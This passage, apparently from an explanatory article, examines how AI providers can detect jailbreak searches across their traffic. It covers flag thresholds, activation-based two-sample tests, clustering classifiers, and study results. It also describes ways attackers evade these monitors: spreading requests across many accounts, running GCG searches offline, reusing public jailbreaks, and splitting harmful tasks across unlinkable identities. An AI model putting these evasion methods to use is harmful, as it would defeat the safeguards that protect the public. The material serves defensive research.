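A threshold of three would still put about 1,500 honest customers under suspicion, so the provider should have people review these accounts before banning anyone. A threshold of five looks almost perfect, since an attacker who averages 40 flags is practically certain to exceed it.

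In practice, false flags cluster on some accounts because people tend to keep asking about the same subjects. Suppose 1% of the ten million accounts belong to people who work with dangerous chemicals or microbes, and the classifier flags 2% of their harmless requests. These 100,000 accounts would then average four false flags each, and about 37,000 of them would reach five. The overall flag rate could still be 0.05%. A provider would have to compare such users with others in the same line of work, or look at what the flagged requests have in common.

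The attacker can also open more accounts. If they spread 200 requests over 200 accounts, about 40 accounts get one flag each. The provider can't distinguish those 40 from the 950,000 honest accounts with at least one flag unless it can link them, for example through payment details or similar wording.

### Comparing a group of requests with ordinary traffic

Counting flags depends on the classifier recognising at least some of the attempts. The ICML paper instead asks whether a group of requests, taken together, looks different from ordinary traffic. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. If $P$ is the distribution of ordinary requests and $Q$ is the distribution that produced the new group, the test starts from the assumption

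$$H_0:\ P=Q$$

and raises an alarm if the difference between the samples would be very unlikely under it. A calibrated test has a known false-alarm rate. If the provider sets it at 1%, about one in 100 groups of ordinary requests will cause an alarm.

The proposed test compares the model's internal activations instead of the words in the requests. It needs a reference collection of requests without attacks, but no examples of the attacks it is meant to detect. The test is adaptive, meaning it learns from the data which features of the activations best separate the reference requests from those being tested. It reports those features along with a score, so an analyst can see why the test flagged the requests.

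*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test* reports significantly better detection than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3. The test also revealed two groups of jailbreaks in nearly perpendicular directions, one of prompts that wrap the request in other text and one of direct prompts. The paper presents this as evidence against a single refusal direction. But the same division appeared in harmless prompts, so it may have more to do with how people write prompts than with refusal.

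The main difficulty is dilution, because attacks make up a tiny part of real traffic. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the requests in a group are attacks, and attacks score $d$ standard deviations higher than ordinary requests on some feature. The group's average then rises by only $\varepsilon d$. The average of $n$ requests varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so to make the rise four times as large as this chance variation, the provider needs about

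$$n=\left(\frac{4}{\varepsilon d}\right)^2$$

With $d=2$, a group must contain 400 requests if 10% of them are attacks and 40,000 if 1% are, because attacks that are ten times rarer require a group 100 times as large. At a rate of 1,000 attacks in 10 million prompts, the provider would need 400 million requests, or 40 days of traffic. In that time, a news story or a school holiday would change ordinary traffic far more than the attacks do. The formula covers only a simple test on one feature, and a better test would need fewer requests. Even so, a provider would probably do better to first divide the traffic into smaller groups in which an attacker's requests would be concentrated.

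### Grouping similar requests

Sabolić and colleagues tested a defence that forms such groups by meaning, so it can connect requests from different accounts. A classifier that looks at one request $x_t$ at a time computes $C(x_t)$. A stateful classifier also uses a record $S$ of earlier requests, which it updates each time:

$$C_s(x_t,S_{t-1}),\qquad S_t=U(S_{t-1},x_t)$$

In their version, the record is a set of clusters. The system turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then adds the request to the most similar cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. Once a cluster has five requests, a second language model checks whether a sample of them looks like an attack. If it does, the system blocks every later request that is assigned to that cluster.

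The researchers attacked this defence on 35 HarmBench requests, with recent language models as the classifiers. An attack counted as a success if it got the harmful request past the classifiers.

| Attack | One request at a time | With clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues' automated attack | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

Clustering worked because the attackers' requests were so alike. Once the system had blocked their cluster, every new variation got the same answer, so the answers no longer helped guide the search. But the tests contained no ordinary traffic, so they didn't measure how well the defence finds an attack among millions of other requests. When the researchers adapted the attacks to the defence, under conditions that favoured the attacker, the attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the requests.

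Clustering also creates a new kind of false alarm. A blocked cluster stays blocked for everyone, so an honest user can be refused because of what somebody else asked earlier. Until the fifth similar request arrives, only the ordinary classifier can stop an attack. Counting flags is even slower. An attacker whose requests are flagged 20% of the time sends an average of 25 to reach a threshold of five flags, and one of those requests may already have worked.

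### Attacks that leave few failures

Traffic-level monitoring can only detect a search run on the provider's system. An attacker who runs GCG on a downloaded model makes all the failed attempts on their own computer. They can test each string on hundreds of requests there and send the provider only the best string. Jailbreaks found on small open models have transferred directly to leading systems, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026).

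Some attackers don't need to search for an attack. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting failures would not have helped in that case, but Active Monitoring might have, because it checks what a string does regardless of how the attacker found it.

Attacks are harder to prepare offline when the provider uses private classifiers. An attacker can download a model similar to the target but not the classifier in front of it, and a string that suppresses the model's refusals will not necessarily get past the classifier. Attackers may therefore have to experiment on the live system, where the provider can see their failures. Private classifiers and traffic-level monitoring probably work better together than either would alone.

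How well monitoring works depends on whether the provider can tell which requests belong together. Many proposals assume that each user keeps the same account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defender who tracks each user's history, but acknowledges that attackers may switch between accounts.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied a different attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, sends them from identities that the provider cannot link, and combines the answers elsewhere. They tested ten defences, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated harmless requests. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests. On types of task that were new to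 the defences, the attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

A search for a universal string should be easier to detect than this, because its failed attempts look harmful even individually. But the attacker can also spread these requests over unconnected accounts. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs additional information or constraints, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for opening new accounts.

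These measures affect honest users too. A provider that requires proof of identity will turn away some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and one that compares requests across accounts has to keep a record of what its users ask. Privacy also makes the defences hard for outsiders to evaluate. Piet and colleagues write that the most accurate test of a detector would use providers' real traffic, but that privacy restrictions rule this out, so they built their collection from public sources.
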